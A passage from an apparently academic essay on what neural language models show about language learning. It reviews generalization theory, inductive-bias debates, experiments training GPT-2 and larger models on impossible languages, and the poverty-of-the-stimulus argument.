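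Zhang and colleagues explain that in linear models, gradient descent starting from zero reaches the exact fit whose squared parameters have the smallest sum. In the example, that sum is 1. A model with only one of the four features would need a parameter of 2, whose square is 4. Adding parameters can therefore let a model fit the same data with smaller values. When a model has barely enough parameters to fit every noisy observation, it may have only one solution, with extreme parameter values. With more parameters, it has many solutions, and training tends to find one with less extreme values.

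Small parameters only partly explain why a model generalizes. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed images of handwritten digits, their kernel method's error fell from 1.2 to 0.6 percent, even though the size of its solution rose from about 220 to 390. In 2021, they wrote that a full mathematical account of generalization in deep learning was still a challenge.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older theory already covers these results. The key idea is a soft inductive bias, which leaves every solution available but favors some over others. Wilson's main example is a polynomial with many terms:

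f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_J x^J

Training minimizes the error on the data plus a penalty of γ^j w_j² for each term, where w_j is the coefficient of x^j and γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 adds a penalty of 2 on the x term and 1,024 on the x¹⁰ term. When the data points lie on a straight line, training therefore produces a straight line, although the model could fit the same points with countless more complicated curves. The trained model uses the higher terms when the data are complicated.

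Wilson compared three polynomials on problems of varying difficulty: one with terms up to x², one with terms up to x¹⁵, and a version of the second with the penalty added. The penalized polynomial matched or beat the other two on every problem, with every amount of training data. A penalized polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵⁰ could fit pure noise exactly and still describe simple data sensibly. Gaussian processes, a kind of kernel method, also reproduced the CIFAR10 results with partly random labels. So neural networks are not the only models that can both memorize and generalize.

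The theory Wilson recommends gives each hypothesis h a prior weight P(h) before the data arrive. For error rates, it implies that with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of training examples. The size of the whole hypothesis space does not appear in the formula, only the weight of the hypothesis that the learner chose. If the prior halves the weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit in its description, the formula rewards networks that compress well.

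The random-label experiment fits this account. Suppose a network that has learned the true labels of the 50,000 CIFAR10 images compresses to 10,000 bits. With δ = 0.01, the second term is about 0.26, so if the network makes no training errors, it probably gets at most 26 percent of new images wrong. A network that has memorized random labels must contain those labels, since anyone with the images could use it to recover them. By the counting argument, nearly every list of 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, which makes the second term 1.07. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the formula gives no guarantee, which is correct because the network can only guess the labels of new images.

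*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a related family of results, called PAC-Bayes, in similar terms. A learner may adapt to its data, but the bound on its error on new data loosens as it adapts more. None of these results explains why training finds compressible networks. Ebtekar and colleagues warn that although a wide hypothesis space makes it likely that some hypothesis fits, a learner with soft preferences will still overfit if those preferences do not suit the problem.

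### Do learners need hard limits?

One reason generative linguists expected Universal Grammar to be restrictive was that learners with too many hypotheses were supposed to overfit. Futrell and Mahowald argue that deep learning has undermined this reasoning, which they say wrongly equated the range of hypotheses a learner can represent with its inductive bias. Very flexible networks generalize well, so learning does not require sharp limits on those hypotheses. Linguists can still propose that children have such limits, but they now have to add that the limits are not necessary for learning. Futrell and Mahowald call this "still a viable hypothesis" but say it has lost its elegance.

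A single learner that generalizes without sharp limits on what it can fit refutes the claim that every learner needs such limits. But it gives no reason to think that children lack them. The most successful networks are also trained on far more text than any child hears, and a learner with less data might need the limits.

Kodner and colleagues argue that feasible learning requires a restricted set of hypotheses. They cite results from computational learning theory showing that no algorithm can learn every computable concept from arbitrary data within feasible limits of time and data, and they estimate that children hear at most about ten million tokens a year. Piantadosi had appealed to an ideal learner, described by Chater and Vitányi, that can learn any computable language. Kodner and colleagues reply that this learner relies on calculations that no computer can carry out, and that its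 data must come from a computable source.

This conclusion goes further than the theorems. They imply that a feasible learner will fail on some concepts, but it could fail because it learns them too slowly, not because it excludes them. Suppose a child initially favors one grammar so strongly that a rival would need 1,000 favorable sentences to become equally plausible. If the child hears only 200, she will behave as if the rival were impossible. A strong soft bias can therefore be indistinguishable from a hard one over the amount of speech a child hears. Kodner and colleagues are right that learning from little data requires strong preferences, but those preferences need not be absolute.

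They also object to Piantadosi's description of the networks as "relatively unconstrained", and repeat Rawski and Heinz's warning that "ignorance of bias does not imply absence of bias." They cite a 2020 experiment in which Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained several kinds of network on a small dataset that fitted both a hierarchical rule and a linear one. Transformers and LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) with attention learned the hierarchical rule, while convolutional networks and LSTMs without attention learned the linear one. This is a good reason not to assume that a network that succeeds with language started as a blank slate. It also counts against the flexibility argument, because it shows that flexible networks have definite and differing biases. Futrell and Mahowald agree that learning without any inductive bias is impossible.

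Emmanuel Chemla and Ryan Nefdt extend the point in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, where they distinguish several meanings of "general learner" and find that language models fit none of them. A learner without biases could only repeat its training data. Mathematical results about learners that can eventually acquire any language in a set apply only to restricted sets, and the learner may require infinite training. A network that handles both language and images may still process them differently, because a large network has room for separate parts that do separate jobs.

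Their most original argument is that today's language models are not ordinary, off-the-shelf learners. Companies and universities have tried out millions of models, by Chemla and Nefdt's estimate, and kept the ones that did best on tests of language. Today's models have therefore been optimized twice, once in training and once through this selection, which resembles evolution. If engineers selected a learner because it was good at language, its success cannot show that learning language requires no special bias. To show that, researchers would have to sample learners at random from those with no particular bias for language. Chemla and Nefdt know of no one who has tried this.

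Engineers' selection of network designs does not weaken the conclusion that English has structure. Even if they could pick the best of a million designs separately for each text, the best design would save 48,000 bits on at most about one sequence in 2^47,980. But selection could easily have determined how networks generalize from ambiguous sentences, because choosing between a learner that favors agreement with the subject and one that favors agreement with the nearest noun takes only one bit of information. Chemla and Nefdt's argument is therefore a serious problem for anyone who cites language models as evidence against innate biases. It does not undermine Futrell and Mahowald's inference, which requires a learner without sharp limits but allows it to have biases suited to language. In their later reply to critics, Futrell and Mahowald accept that soft biases in humans may be innate and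 specific to language.

In *You can't be neutral on a moving train*, a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Rawski and Heinz (2026) dispute the distinction between hard and soft biases. They argue that Wilson's soft biases are actually hard, because the theory assumes a fixed set of computable hypotheses, a fixed prior tied to the architecture, independent training examples and a bounded loss. They also reject the contrast between general and language-specific biases, arguing that every supposedly general bias suits some tasks better than others and is therefore also specific.

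Futrell and Mahowald answer that these definitions make the terms trivial. No learner can consider uncomputable hypotheses, so every learner would have a hard bias. Every learner also depends on its architecture, so every learner would count as domain-specific. In the usual sense, a domain-general learner is one whose biases do not limit it to language. They say theorists were surprised that a network's preferences within its hypothesis space matter more than the outer limits of that space.

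Futrell and Mahowald have the stronger case in this dispute over terminology, because hard and soft biases make different predictions. Given enough evidence, a learner with a soft bias against a grammar will eventually acquire it, but a learner with a hard bias against it never will. Some items on Rawski and Heinz's list are also conditions of a theorem rather than limits on what a learner can represent. Wilson notes that later versions of the theorem allow for unbounded losses and for text, where each token depends on earlier ones.

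Rawski and Heinz make another objection that is harder to answer. A preference helps a learner only if it matches the problems the learner faces, and they complain that Futrell and Mahowald never formally establish this match. Calling the preference a bias toward simplicity does not establish it either, because, as Ebtekar and colleagues observe, any preference can count as a preference for simplicity if the description language gives the favored hypotheses short descriptions. Saying that networks prefer simple hypotheses therefore supports no theory of language until someone specifies the kind of simplicity and shows that human languages have it.

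## Experiments with languages no human speaks

If Premise 1 holds for new data, a neural sequence model should learn an impossible language as easily as a real one. Researchers test this prediction by rewriting real text according to a rule that no human language follows. They train one network on the rewritten text and another on the original, then compare how well each predicts new text in the language it was trained on. Networks have learned some of these impossible languages clearly less well than the original, and others almost as well. Linguists disagree about which result matters.

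### What the loss measures

The average surprise behind a network's perplexity is its loss. In expectation, the loss on new text has two parts:

expected loss = entropy of the source + excess error

The entropy is the average surprise of a predictor that knows the true probability of every continuation. The excess error is the surprise added because the network's probabilities differ from the true ones. Only the excess error measures how well the network learned, so a difference in perplexity between two languages indicates a difference in learning only if the languages have the same entropy.

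Suppose a language has four equally likely sentences: "dogs chase cats", "birds eat seeds", "children read books" and "farmers grow wheat". A perfect predictor needs 2 bits per sentence, all for the first word, because the first word determines the other two. Its perplexity per word is 2^(2/3), or about 1.6. If we reverse the word order of every sentence, there are still four equally likely sentences, so a perfect predictor still needs 2 bits for each. The same is true if we instead move the first word of every sentence to the end.

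Suppose we randomly shuffle the words of each sentence every time it appears. Each sentence can appear in six orders, so the language has 24 equally likely strings. A perfect predictor needs log₂ 24 = 4.6 bits per sentence, and its perplexity rises to 2.9. A network that scored 1.6 on the original language and 2.9 on the shuffled one would have learned both perfectly.

Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) state in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* that rewriting texts by a reversible rule, one that lets anyone who knows it recover the original, does not change the entropy of whole texts. If the rule also keeps the number of symbols the same, the average entropy per symbol does not change either. Reversals and fixed reorderings meet both conditions, but random shuffles do not.

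### Reversed, repeated and relabeled English

The *Times* essay supported its claim of "equal facility" with a link to *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* (2020). In that paper, Mitchell and Bowers trained LSTMs on about 90 million words from the English Wikipedia. They inserted a marker at a random point in each sentence and altered what followed. One version reversed the rest of the sentence, so "The man whose dog barks likes apples" became "The man whose dog [marker] apples likes barks". Another repeated an arbitrary word 23 times before the sentence resumed. A third used a fixed list to replace every later word with an unrelated one.

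The test was whether the network scored the correct verb form, singular or plural, higher than the incorrect one when the marker separated the verb from its subject. In the version with repetitions, the repeated word was the wrong form of the verb, as in "The dog [marker] bark bark … bark barks". The network had to count the repetitions to predict where the real verb would appear.

Accuracy was 79.3 percent on ordinary English, 79.3 percent with reversal, 75.6 percent with substituted words and 73.2 percent with repetitions. None of the differences was statistically significant. This is good evidence that an LSTM can track agreement across structures unlike those of any human language, but weaker evidence that it learns them as easily as English. The figure for repetitions has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real drop of several points. Also, Mitchell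 and Bowers tested the networks after 40 passes through the text, by which point a network may be equally accurate on two languages even if it learned one much more slowly.

### GPT-2 on altered English

Kallini and colleagues instead compared perplexities throughout training. They trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch for 3,000 steps on each version of the BabyLM collection, about 100 million words of English chosen to approximate the amount of language available to a child. The table shows their main alterations to the text, treating each word as one token. R marks where a reversal starts, and P marks a plural verb.

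| Version | "They clean the old red car today" |
|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence |
| Deterministic shuffle | One fixed scrambled order for all seven-token sentences, another for all eight-token sentences, and so on |
| Local shuffle | A fixed scrambled order within each window of 3, 5 or 10 tokens |
| Even-odd | They the red today clean old car |
| Partial reversal | They clean R today car red old the |
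| Full reversal | today car red old the R clean They |
| Word hop | They clean the old red car P today |

For a fair comparison, the control text for the reversals also contained the R marker, and the control for word hop had the verb marker directly after the verb. Only the random shuffle changes the entropy, so GPT-2's poor results on it are weak evidence about the model.

The random shuffle gave the highest perplexity, followed by the deterministic shuffles and then the local shuffles, where larger windows gave higher perplexity. Among the shuffled languages, the even-odd version and the local shuffle with windows of three came closest to English. Reversal raised perplexity much less. Kallini and colleagues called the differences for the hopping markers "quite minimal", although the control language still had the lowest perplexity.

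Perplexity averages over every token, and few tokens are verb markers, so Kallini and colleagues also measured how surprising the markers were to the networks. Throughout training, networks gave the marker a higher probability when it belonged directly after the verb than when it belonged four words later. They did better when the rule counted four tokens than when it counted four words, presumably because they process text as tokens. They learned both counting rules, but less well than the rule that put the marker directly after the verb.

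These results contradict the claim of equal facility for GPT-2 trained on this amount of text. But the largest gap attributable to the learner comes from the deterministic shuffles, which are clearly unlike any human language. The gap was small for the counting rule, which is closest to what generative linguists mean by an impossible language. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* quotes Moro's definition of such a language as one in which a word's position in the linear sequence can rigidly determine the grammatical dependencies. Full reversal does not clearly meet this definition, because it mirrors each phrase but keeps its words together, though it does disrupt the relations between pronouns and the words they refer to.

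*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) objects that the ordering of languages from less to more impossible is arbitrary, because no theory explains why one should rank above another. Kallini and colleagues had conceded that there is no agreed definition of an impossible language, but their comparisons with English do not need one. The objection is stronger against any claim that the more impossible a language is, the harder it is for GPT-2 to learn.

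### Counting words or finding phrases

Hunter accepts that the word-hop rule is impossible for humans but argues that Kallini and colleagues compared it with the wrong alternative. In the control language, the marker always directly follows the verb, so the comparison is between a counting rule and no displacement at all. Linguists find it striking that human languages use phrases, and never counting, to locate related words that stand apart. A test of whether GPT-2 shares this asymmetry must separate the marker from the verb in both languages.

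Hunter proposes a language in which the marker follows the phrase that accompanies the verb, typically its object. Using S for a singular verb, the two rules give:

- Counting: "He clean the bookshelf with glee S" and "He clean it with a big S red broom"
- Phrases: "He clean the bookshelf S with glee" and "He clean it S with a big red broom"

If GPT-2 learned the phrase rule more easily, that would be evidence of the relevant bias. Hunter admits that the experiment is hard to build, because a program would have to find the right phrase in millions of sentences and linguists dispute some of the analyses. An alternative design keeps the control language and places the counted marker four words after where an auxiliary such as "will" would go. But then the word before the marker is always a verb in one language and could be anything in the other, which might make the first language easier to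 learn for a reason unrelated to the bias.

The two rules also put the marker at different distances from the verb. The phrase rule puts it one word away in "He clean it S", while the counting rule always puts it four words away. GPT-2 might learn the phrase rule faster simply because its markers tend to be closer to the verb. A fair test would have to match the distances under the two rules, for instance by including enough long objects.

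Hunter's criticism doesn't change the fact that the original finding is evidence that GPT-2 learns some languages more easily than others. But it removes the best reason to think that GPT-2 prefers rules based on phrases to rules based on counting, as generative linguists say humans do.

### Beyond English

Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, extended the method to 12 languages from four families. They trained GPT-2 on translations of the same roughly one million sentences (about 10 million words in English), with three runs for each language and alteration. In 11 of the 12 languages, the real version had a lower average perplexity than every altered version every time they measured it. The exception was Italian, where the version with neighboring tokens swapped in pairs had a slightly lower perplexity than the original, but the difference was well within chance.

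The separation did not hold across different languages. Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexities than English with its words shuffled in windows of three. A simple classifier that used perplexity to separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones scored 0.75, where 1 would be perfect.

This second comparison is much harder to interpret, because Turkish is not a reversible rewriting of English. Even translations that contain exactly the same information may have different numbers of tokens. If a sentence carries 60 bits, its per-token perplexity is 64 when it has 10 tokens and 32 when it has 12. A real language can therefore score worse than an altered version of another language without being harder to learn.

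Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, got a very different result when they compared each language with altered versions of itself. They trained GPT-2 on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of nine languages and on six altered versions of each. The real language was easier on average over the course of training in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892). Many pairs of learning curves were almost identical.

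A count of this kind gives every comparison equal weight, however small the difference. One alteration only swapped the first and third tokens of each sentence, and another was full reversal, which other studies also found to be a mild change. For each of these two, the altered version was easier than the real language in seven of nine languages. In the remaining 36 comparisons the real language was easier 24 times, although a subset chosen after the fact should be interpreted with caution. The experiments took about 81 hours of computing at roughly an hour each, which matches one run for each of the 81 sets of text, so some of the small differences may be due to the random starting parameters.

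Ziv and colleagues also point to differences in method. They split text at spaces, whereas Kallini and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used existing tokenizers that divide words into parts. They also left out the warm-up, the initial period of training when the size of the parameter changes gradually increases. They acknowledge that such choices could reverse the pattern, but argue that a bias worth comparing with a human one should not be so fragile. That is a reasonable standard for the claim that transformers in general prefer human languages. But a fragile bias would not show that transformers have no preferences, because the training procedure is part of the learner, and different procedures can give the same architecture different biases.

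An earlier paper by Ziv, Lan, Chemla and Katzir, *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025), also gave mixed results. According to Bowers and Mitchell, it reports that the models learn several impossible languages well, including partially reversed ones.

Languages that put verbs before objects, like English, also tend to put prepositions before nouns, while Japanese puts verbs after objects and postpositions after nouns. Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models on versions of real languages altered to break correlations of this kind, which made them unlike any attested language, or at least very unusual. According to the summary by McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, the models reached similar perplexities on the real and altered languages but learned the altered ones more slowly.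 Bowers and Mitchell note that Xu and colleagues warned that errors in constructing the altered text might explain some or all of the difference.

Yang and colleagues tested another generalization, Greenberg's Universal 20, which concerns the order of words like "these", "three" and "old" around a noun. Perplexity did not distinguish the orders found in human languages from those never found. In a separate test, however, the networks generalized better to new cases when the order was one found in human languages. A learner can thus predict two languages about equally well but generalize better from one of them, so perplexity alone may miss a bias.

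### Larger models that already know English

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, reported that the impossible languages of Kallini and colleagues are much less difficult for larger models. They trained GPT-2, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.2 and five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on a BabyLM collection of about 10 million words. The table shows the percentage increase in perplexity for each altered language over its matching control language. Column headings give parameter counts in millions (M) or billions (B).

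| Alteration | GPT-2 114M | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 88.2 | 91.8 | 33.6 | 39.4 | 39.3 |
| Deterministic shuffle | 58.3 | 39.3 | 36.6 | 21.8 | 22.5 | 17.0 |
| Even-odd | 30.3 | 17.0 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| Word hop | 32.9 | 14.5 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Partial reversal | 9.9 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
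| Full reversal | 1.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | – | – | – |

The gap for deterministic shuffles falls from 58 percent in GPT-2 to 37 percent in the larger Llama, and Llama does no worse when text is fully reversed. Jia and colleagues conclude that their findings agree better with Chomsky's claim than the results from small models did.

However, the Llama models had already trained on about 9 trillion tokens of ordinary text, and the Qwen models on about 18 trillion, before Jia and colleagues trained them further on the impossible languages. A network that has already learned which English words tend to occur together only needs to learn how the alteration rearranges them. The experiment therefore shows that a trained network can adapt to a new order, but it does not reveal the inductive bias that the learner started with.

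The table also does not show that size alone closes the gap. Among the Qwen models, which all had the same amount of earlier training, the gap for deterministic shuffles was 21.8 percent at half a billion parameters and 22.5 percent at 7 billion. It fell only in the largest Qwen model. GPT-2 and Llama differ in size, earlier training and tokenizer, so nobody can attribute the drop between them to any one of these differences.

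Jia and colleagues attribute the results to a shift from grammar to meaning. They argue that large models cope with any alteration that preserves a sentence's meaning, and that the random shuffle stays hard because it doesn't preserve meaning. Entropy is a simpler explanation. As a network approaches perfect prediction, its excess error disappears, so the gap between ordinary English and any reversible alteration of it must shrink towards zero. A random shuffle adds uncertainty that no predictor can remove, so its gap remains, and can even grow in percentage terms as the network gets better at ordinary English.

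Results for smaller models also vary. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, found that reversing English raised GPT-2's loss to as much as 2.25 times its level on normal English but made little difference to LSTMs. They ran each condition only once, so their results are much weaker evidence than the repeated runs of Kallini and colleagues, in which reversal made little difference to GPT-2.

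### Words that predict each other

Full reversal is easy to learn and deterministic shuffling is hard, although both are fixed rules that preserve entropy. Kallini and colleagues suggest that the reason is information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to be close together. For example, "ice" is a strong clue to "cream". Reversal keeps the two words adjacent, while a shuffle may put ten words between them.

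Reordering a string's symbols can change its locality without changing its entropy. For example, a computer could toss two coins and write each result twice, so that heads followed by tails gives HHTT. Swapping the two middle symbols turns this into HTHT. Either way, the string carries 2 bits, one for each coin. A predictor might receive only its position in the string and the previous symbol. In the original order, it would have 1 bit of uncertainty about each of the first and third symbols and none about the others, or 2 bits in all. In the new order, the previous symbol always comes from the other coin, so the predictor would have 1 bit of uncertainty about every symbol, or 4 in all. If it received the previous two symbols, the total would return to 2 bits.

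Someya and colleagues turned this idea into a measure, local entropy, which is the average uncertainty about the next word given a fixed number of preceding words. They reversibly rewrote about 5 million tokens of news text to produce 124 versions, including the original, and trained small transformers and LSTMs on each. With three preceding words, local entropy was 2.92 for English, 2.98 for reversed English, 3.76 for the even-odd order and 4.60 for deterministic shuffles. Across all versions, local entropy accounted for about 92 percent of the variation in loss for both kinds of network.

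Since 100 of the 124 versions were local shuffles, the sample is less diverse than its size suggests. To check that the result did not depend on English, Someya and colleagues also trained networks on strings from 225 randomly built automata, simple machines that move between states and emit symbols. Networks again had more excess error on languages with higher local entropy. The researchers caution that these results are correlations and do not show how local uncertainty impedes learning.

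McInnerney and colleagues tested the idea with languages in which nearby symbols carry no information about the next one. They generated several sequences from a six-symbol alphabet and interleaved them, as the rearranged coin string interleaves two coins. In the control languages, they put the same sequences one after another, which keeps the entropy the same. In the most extreme language, the eight preceding symbols didn't help predict the next one, so a predictor had to use the ninth.

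GPT-2 eventually reached a loss within 1 percent of the theoretical minimum on all these languages. But it learned the interleaved ones more slowly, and the delay generally grew with the distance between related symbols. A different type of transformer, trained to fill in missing words using context on both sides, learned the interleaved and control languages equally easily. The preference for locality may therefore come from predicting symbols in order, though the two models also differ in other ways.

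These results suggest that some of the gaps in the earlier experiments are differences in learning speed, which might shrink with more text and training. These differences would still matter for a learner with as little data as a child. However, the six-symbol languages are so simple that success on them does not guarantee success on shuffled English.

Humans plausibly share the models' preference for local patterns. People also take in sentences word by word, their memory of earlier words fades, and human languages tend to keep related words together. The models' preference is therefore somewhat relevant to theories that explain grammar by the demands of communication and memory. It does not explain subject agreement, because it would favor a rule that the verb agrees with the nearest noun. If a network learns the English rule from text that fits both rules, some other bias must be responsible.

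### What people do with invented rules

The argument that language models are unlike humans depends on what humans can learn. In 1993, Neil Smith and colleagues taught an invented language called Epun to Christopher, a man with an exceptional talent for languages, and to a group of ordinary adults. According to Mitchell and Bowers, everyone learned the natural parts of Epun. Only the ordinary adults eventually mastered an unnatural rule based on grammatical structure, which expressed negation by reversing the subject and verb. Nobody mastered a rule that marked emphasis on the third word of a sentence. Smith and colleagues concluded that Christopher relied on an intact language faculty, while the others could also draw on general reasoning.

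In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in 2003, Musso and colleagues taught German speakers modified versions of Italian and Japanese that mixed real rules with invented ones. One invented rule formed a question by reversing the word order of the whole statement, and another placed the negative marker after the third word. According to Mitchell and Bowers, the learners mastered both kinds of rule but responded faster with the real ones. Brain scans showed that activity in Broca's area was positively correlated with learning the real rules, but people who performed better on the invented rules tended to show less activity there.

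Moro, who was one of the experimenters, and other generative linguists take the scans as evidence that the brain treats possible and impossible languages differently. On this reading, people learn the invented rules as they might learn a puzzle, and nothing comparable happens in a language model. Futrell and Mahowald instead emphasize that the participants learned the impossible version of Italian about as accurately and as quickly as the real one. This makes it unclear whether humans can learn only possible languages, so a model's ability to learn impossible ones cannot disqualify it.

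Both readings are consistent with the results, because one concerns whether a learner can acquire a counting rule at all and the other concerns whether it does so in the same way as it acquires a rule of a real language. Musso's participants and GPT-2 can both acquire a counting rule. The scans suggest that people do not learn it in the same way as a real rule, and perplexity cannot show whether GPT-2 does. Hunter similarly says that people may learn a simple counting rule by using other mental faculties, and that what matters is the asymmetry between counting and phrases.

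Adults who already speak German are also a poor substitute for infants because, like the large models of Jia and colleagues, they learned ordinary language before encountering an altered one. Raising children on an impossible language would settle the matter, but Kallini and Potts (2025) rightly call that experiment deeply unethical in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*.

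### Does success or failure count?

Bowers and Mitchell argue that language models cannot be adequate models of human learning if they learn even some impossible languages. They consider failure on other impossible languages trivial, because no algorithm can do well on every kind of data and a random shuffle has no word order to learn. A deterministic shuffle uses a different arbitrary order for every sentence length, so it amounts to many languages at once and would be harder to learn under any theory.

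They are right about the random shuffle, but their argument about deterministic shuffles fails. There are n! ways to order n tokens, so specifying one order takes log₂ n! bits, and specifying one for every length from 1 to 50 takes about 4,600 bits in total. An ideal learner that considered such rules would need roughly that many extra bits for the whole text, however long it was. In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, GPT-2's perplexity on the deterministic shuffle was 58 percent higher than on English, or about 0.66 extra bits per token. At that rate, the extra bits reach 4,600 after about 7,000 tokens, and the training text contains millions. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from GPT-2's biases rather than the length of the rule.

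The no-free-lunch theorems do not make this finding trivial either. They guarantee that a learner will do badly on some languages, but they don't specify which ones, whereas local entropy predicts which alterations will make a language harder for GPT-2 to learn. Still, many learners quite unlike humans would also struggle with scrambled sentences, so GPT-2's failure on them is only weak evidence of a specifically human bias.

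Researchers also disagree about what Kallini and colleagues found. Bowers and Mitchell write that the study reported two impossible languages that were harder than English and several that GPT-2 learned almost as easily. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every impossible version was harder. The study's plots and description support Futrell and Mahowald on the ranking, since the control language had the lowest perplexity in each of the three groups. The local shuffles with larger windows were also clearly harder, so Bowers and Mitchell's count of two is too low. But they are right that several gaps were small, which the ranking alone doesn't show. The gaps were especially small for reversal and for the hopping markers, whose counting rule had little effect on perplexity.

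Whether success on an impossible language falsifies a claim depends on the claim. If someone proposes GPT-2 as a full account of how children learn, including why they never acquire counting rules as part of their native language, its success with word hop counts heavily against the proposal. That success does not refute the weaker claim that GPT-2 shares one bias with people, such as a preference for local patterns. Futrell and Mahowald make the weaker claim and say explicitly that the models need not share all human biases to be informative.

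Kallini and Potts recommend studying the pattern of successes and failures instead of treating impossible languages as a test that a model passes or fails. They suspect that learning a language is a matter of degree, in people as well as models, which would make any pass mark arbitrary. They would train models on closely matched pairs of possible and impossible languages, including the pairs Hunter proposed, work out which biases explain the results, and state precisely how those biases might correspond to something in human cognition. They would then redesign the models to distinguish the two kinds of language better, perhaps by limiting memory.

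Their plan has one serious risk. If researchers keep adjusting a model until it separates possible languages from impossible ones, the separation is no longer evidence that the model resembles a human learner, because they selected the model for that result. Kallini and Potts hope eventually to use models as evidence about languages that are not clearly possible or impossible. Researchers would first need to hold back some clear cases, as they do with test sentences, and check whether a model tuned on the other cases classifies them correctly.

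## What success shows about how language can be learned

Experimenters can find out what text a neural sequence model received and what its designers did not build into it. The way the model came to fit is therefore informative, contrary to premise 3 of the flexibility argument, under which only the fact that it fits is informative. If a learner without some ingredient X acquires a property P of a language from data D, its success is an existence proof that P can be learned from D without X.

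### Refuting a claim of necessity

Linguists have often claimed that a certain kind of learner must fail to learn language. Futrell and Mahowald recall that in 1957 Chomsky contrasted "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Only the first is grammatical, but Chomsky expected any statistical model to rule out both "on identical grounds", since presumably neither had ever occurred in English. In 2000, the computer scientist Fernando Pereira fitted a simple statistical model to newspaper text, and the model assigned the first sentence about 200,000 times the probability of the second.

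The same model might have learned a scrambled language just as well and given the second sentence the higher probability. The original claim would still be false, because it was that no statistical model could tell the two sentences apart. Similarly, Reinhold Messner and Peter Habeler refuted the claim that nobody could climb Everest without bottled oxygen when they did it in 1978. Whether they could have climbed any other mountain the same way is irrelevant to that claim.

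Flexibility even makes a learner a better test of whether X is necessary for acquiring P. If X is necessary, a learner without it cannot acquire P, however flexible it is otherwise. If X is unnecessary, a flexible learner is more likely to succeed than a rigid one, which may fail for reasons unrelated to X. Success also rules out more claims about what learners need when the learner has fewer relevant biases. For example, the success of a network with built-in phrase structure could refute only the claim that learners need something beyond phrase structure. A critic who says that neural networks could learn anything from ordinary text has conceded that Universal Grammar isn't necessary for learning English from ordinary text.

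To prove that a learner can acquire P from data D without X, experimenters have to show that X was absent, which is difficult when engineers have spent years selecting architectures that do well on language. They also have to show that the learner acquired P and not a shortcut that gives the same answers on the test. If the claim is about children, D has to resemble what a child hears, in kind as well as amount.

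### The poverty of the stimulus

The best-known claim of necessity in linguistics belongs to the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which Chomsky developed from the 1960s onwards:

1. The speech that children hear is compatible with several different rules.
2. It contains too little evidence to exclude the wrong ones.
3. Children reliably arrive at the right rule anyway.
4. A learner with no innate bias towards that rule would not.

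Conclusion: children have such a bias.

Whether the bias is specific to language is a separate question, which Lan, Chemla and Katzir set aside in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*. They ask only whether a learner with no bias toward the rule could learn it from the data. For decades nobody could test this directly. Linguists searched transcripts for sentences that would settle the choice between two rules, but a good learner might use clues the linguists had not thought of, or might dismiss a few decisive sentences as noise. Training a network on the whole body of text at least lets researchers test what can be learned from it instead of guessing.

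The standard example is the English yes/no question. "My walrus can giggle" becomes "Can my walrus giggle?", and two rules would produce this result. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, while the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. For "My walrus that will eat can giggle", the hierarchical rule gives "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?", but the linear rule gives "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?", which no English speaker would say.

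Julie Anne Legate and Charles Yang reported in 2002 that decisive examples of this kind make up less than 0.1 percent of the sentences children hear. But even a rate of one in 2,000 would give a child 1,000 examples in two million sentences, so the percentage alone does not establish that children hear too few to learn from. Children do learn the hierarchical rule. In a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, the younger children (up to about four and a half) formed 38 percent of such questions correctly, and the older ones (up to almost six) formed 80 percent.

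### Questions about newts and walruses

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, tested whether recurrent networks would learn the hierarchical rule without seeing the decisive questions. They generated 120,000 training sentences from an artificial grammar with a 66-word vocabulary. A marker after each sentence indicated whether the network should copy it or turn it into a question. The networks were trained on both tasks with sentences such as "the newt can confuse my yak who will sleep", where the relative clause belongs to the object. When the clause belonged to the subject, as in "the newt who will sleep can confuse my yak", they were trained only to copy. The two rules therefore gave the same result for every question in training but different results for the questions held back for the test.

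The researchers trained 1,200 networks, 100 for each combination of six designs and two versions of the language. The first word of a network's answer shows which auxiliary it moved. LSTMs mostly moved the first auxiliary in the sentence, as did GRUs, a similar design, without attention. Simple recurrent networks had no clear preference. Only GRUs with attention strongly preferred the main clause's auxiliary. All six designs moved that auxiliary more often when the language used "do" and "does", which agree with the subject and so provide another clue to phrase structure.

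One design out of six is enough for an existence proof, but the evidence that this one learned to form questions is weak. Only 3 percent of its answers put the main auxiliary at the front and deleted it, and nothing else, from its original position.

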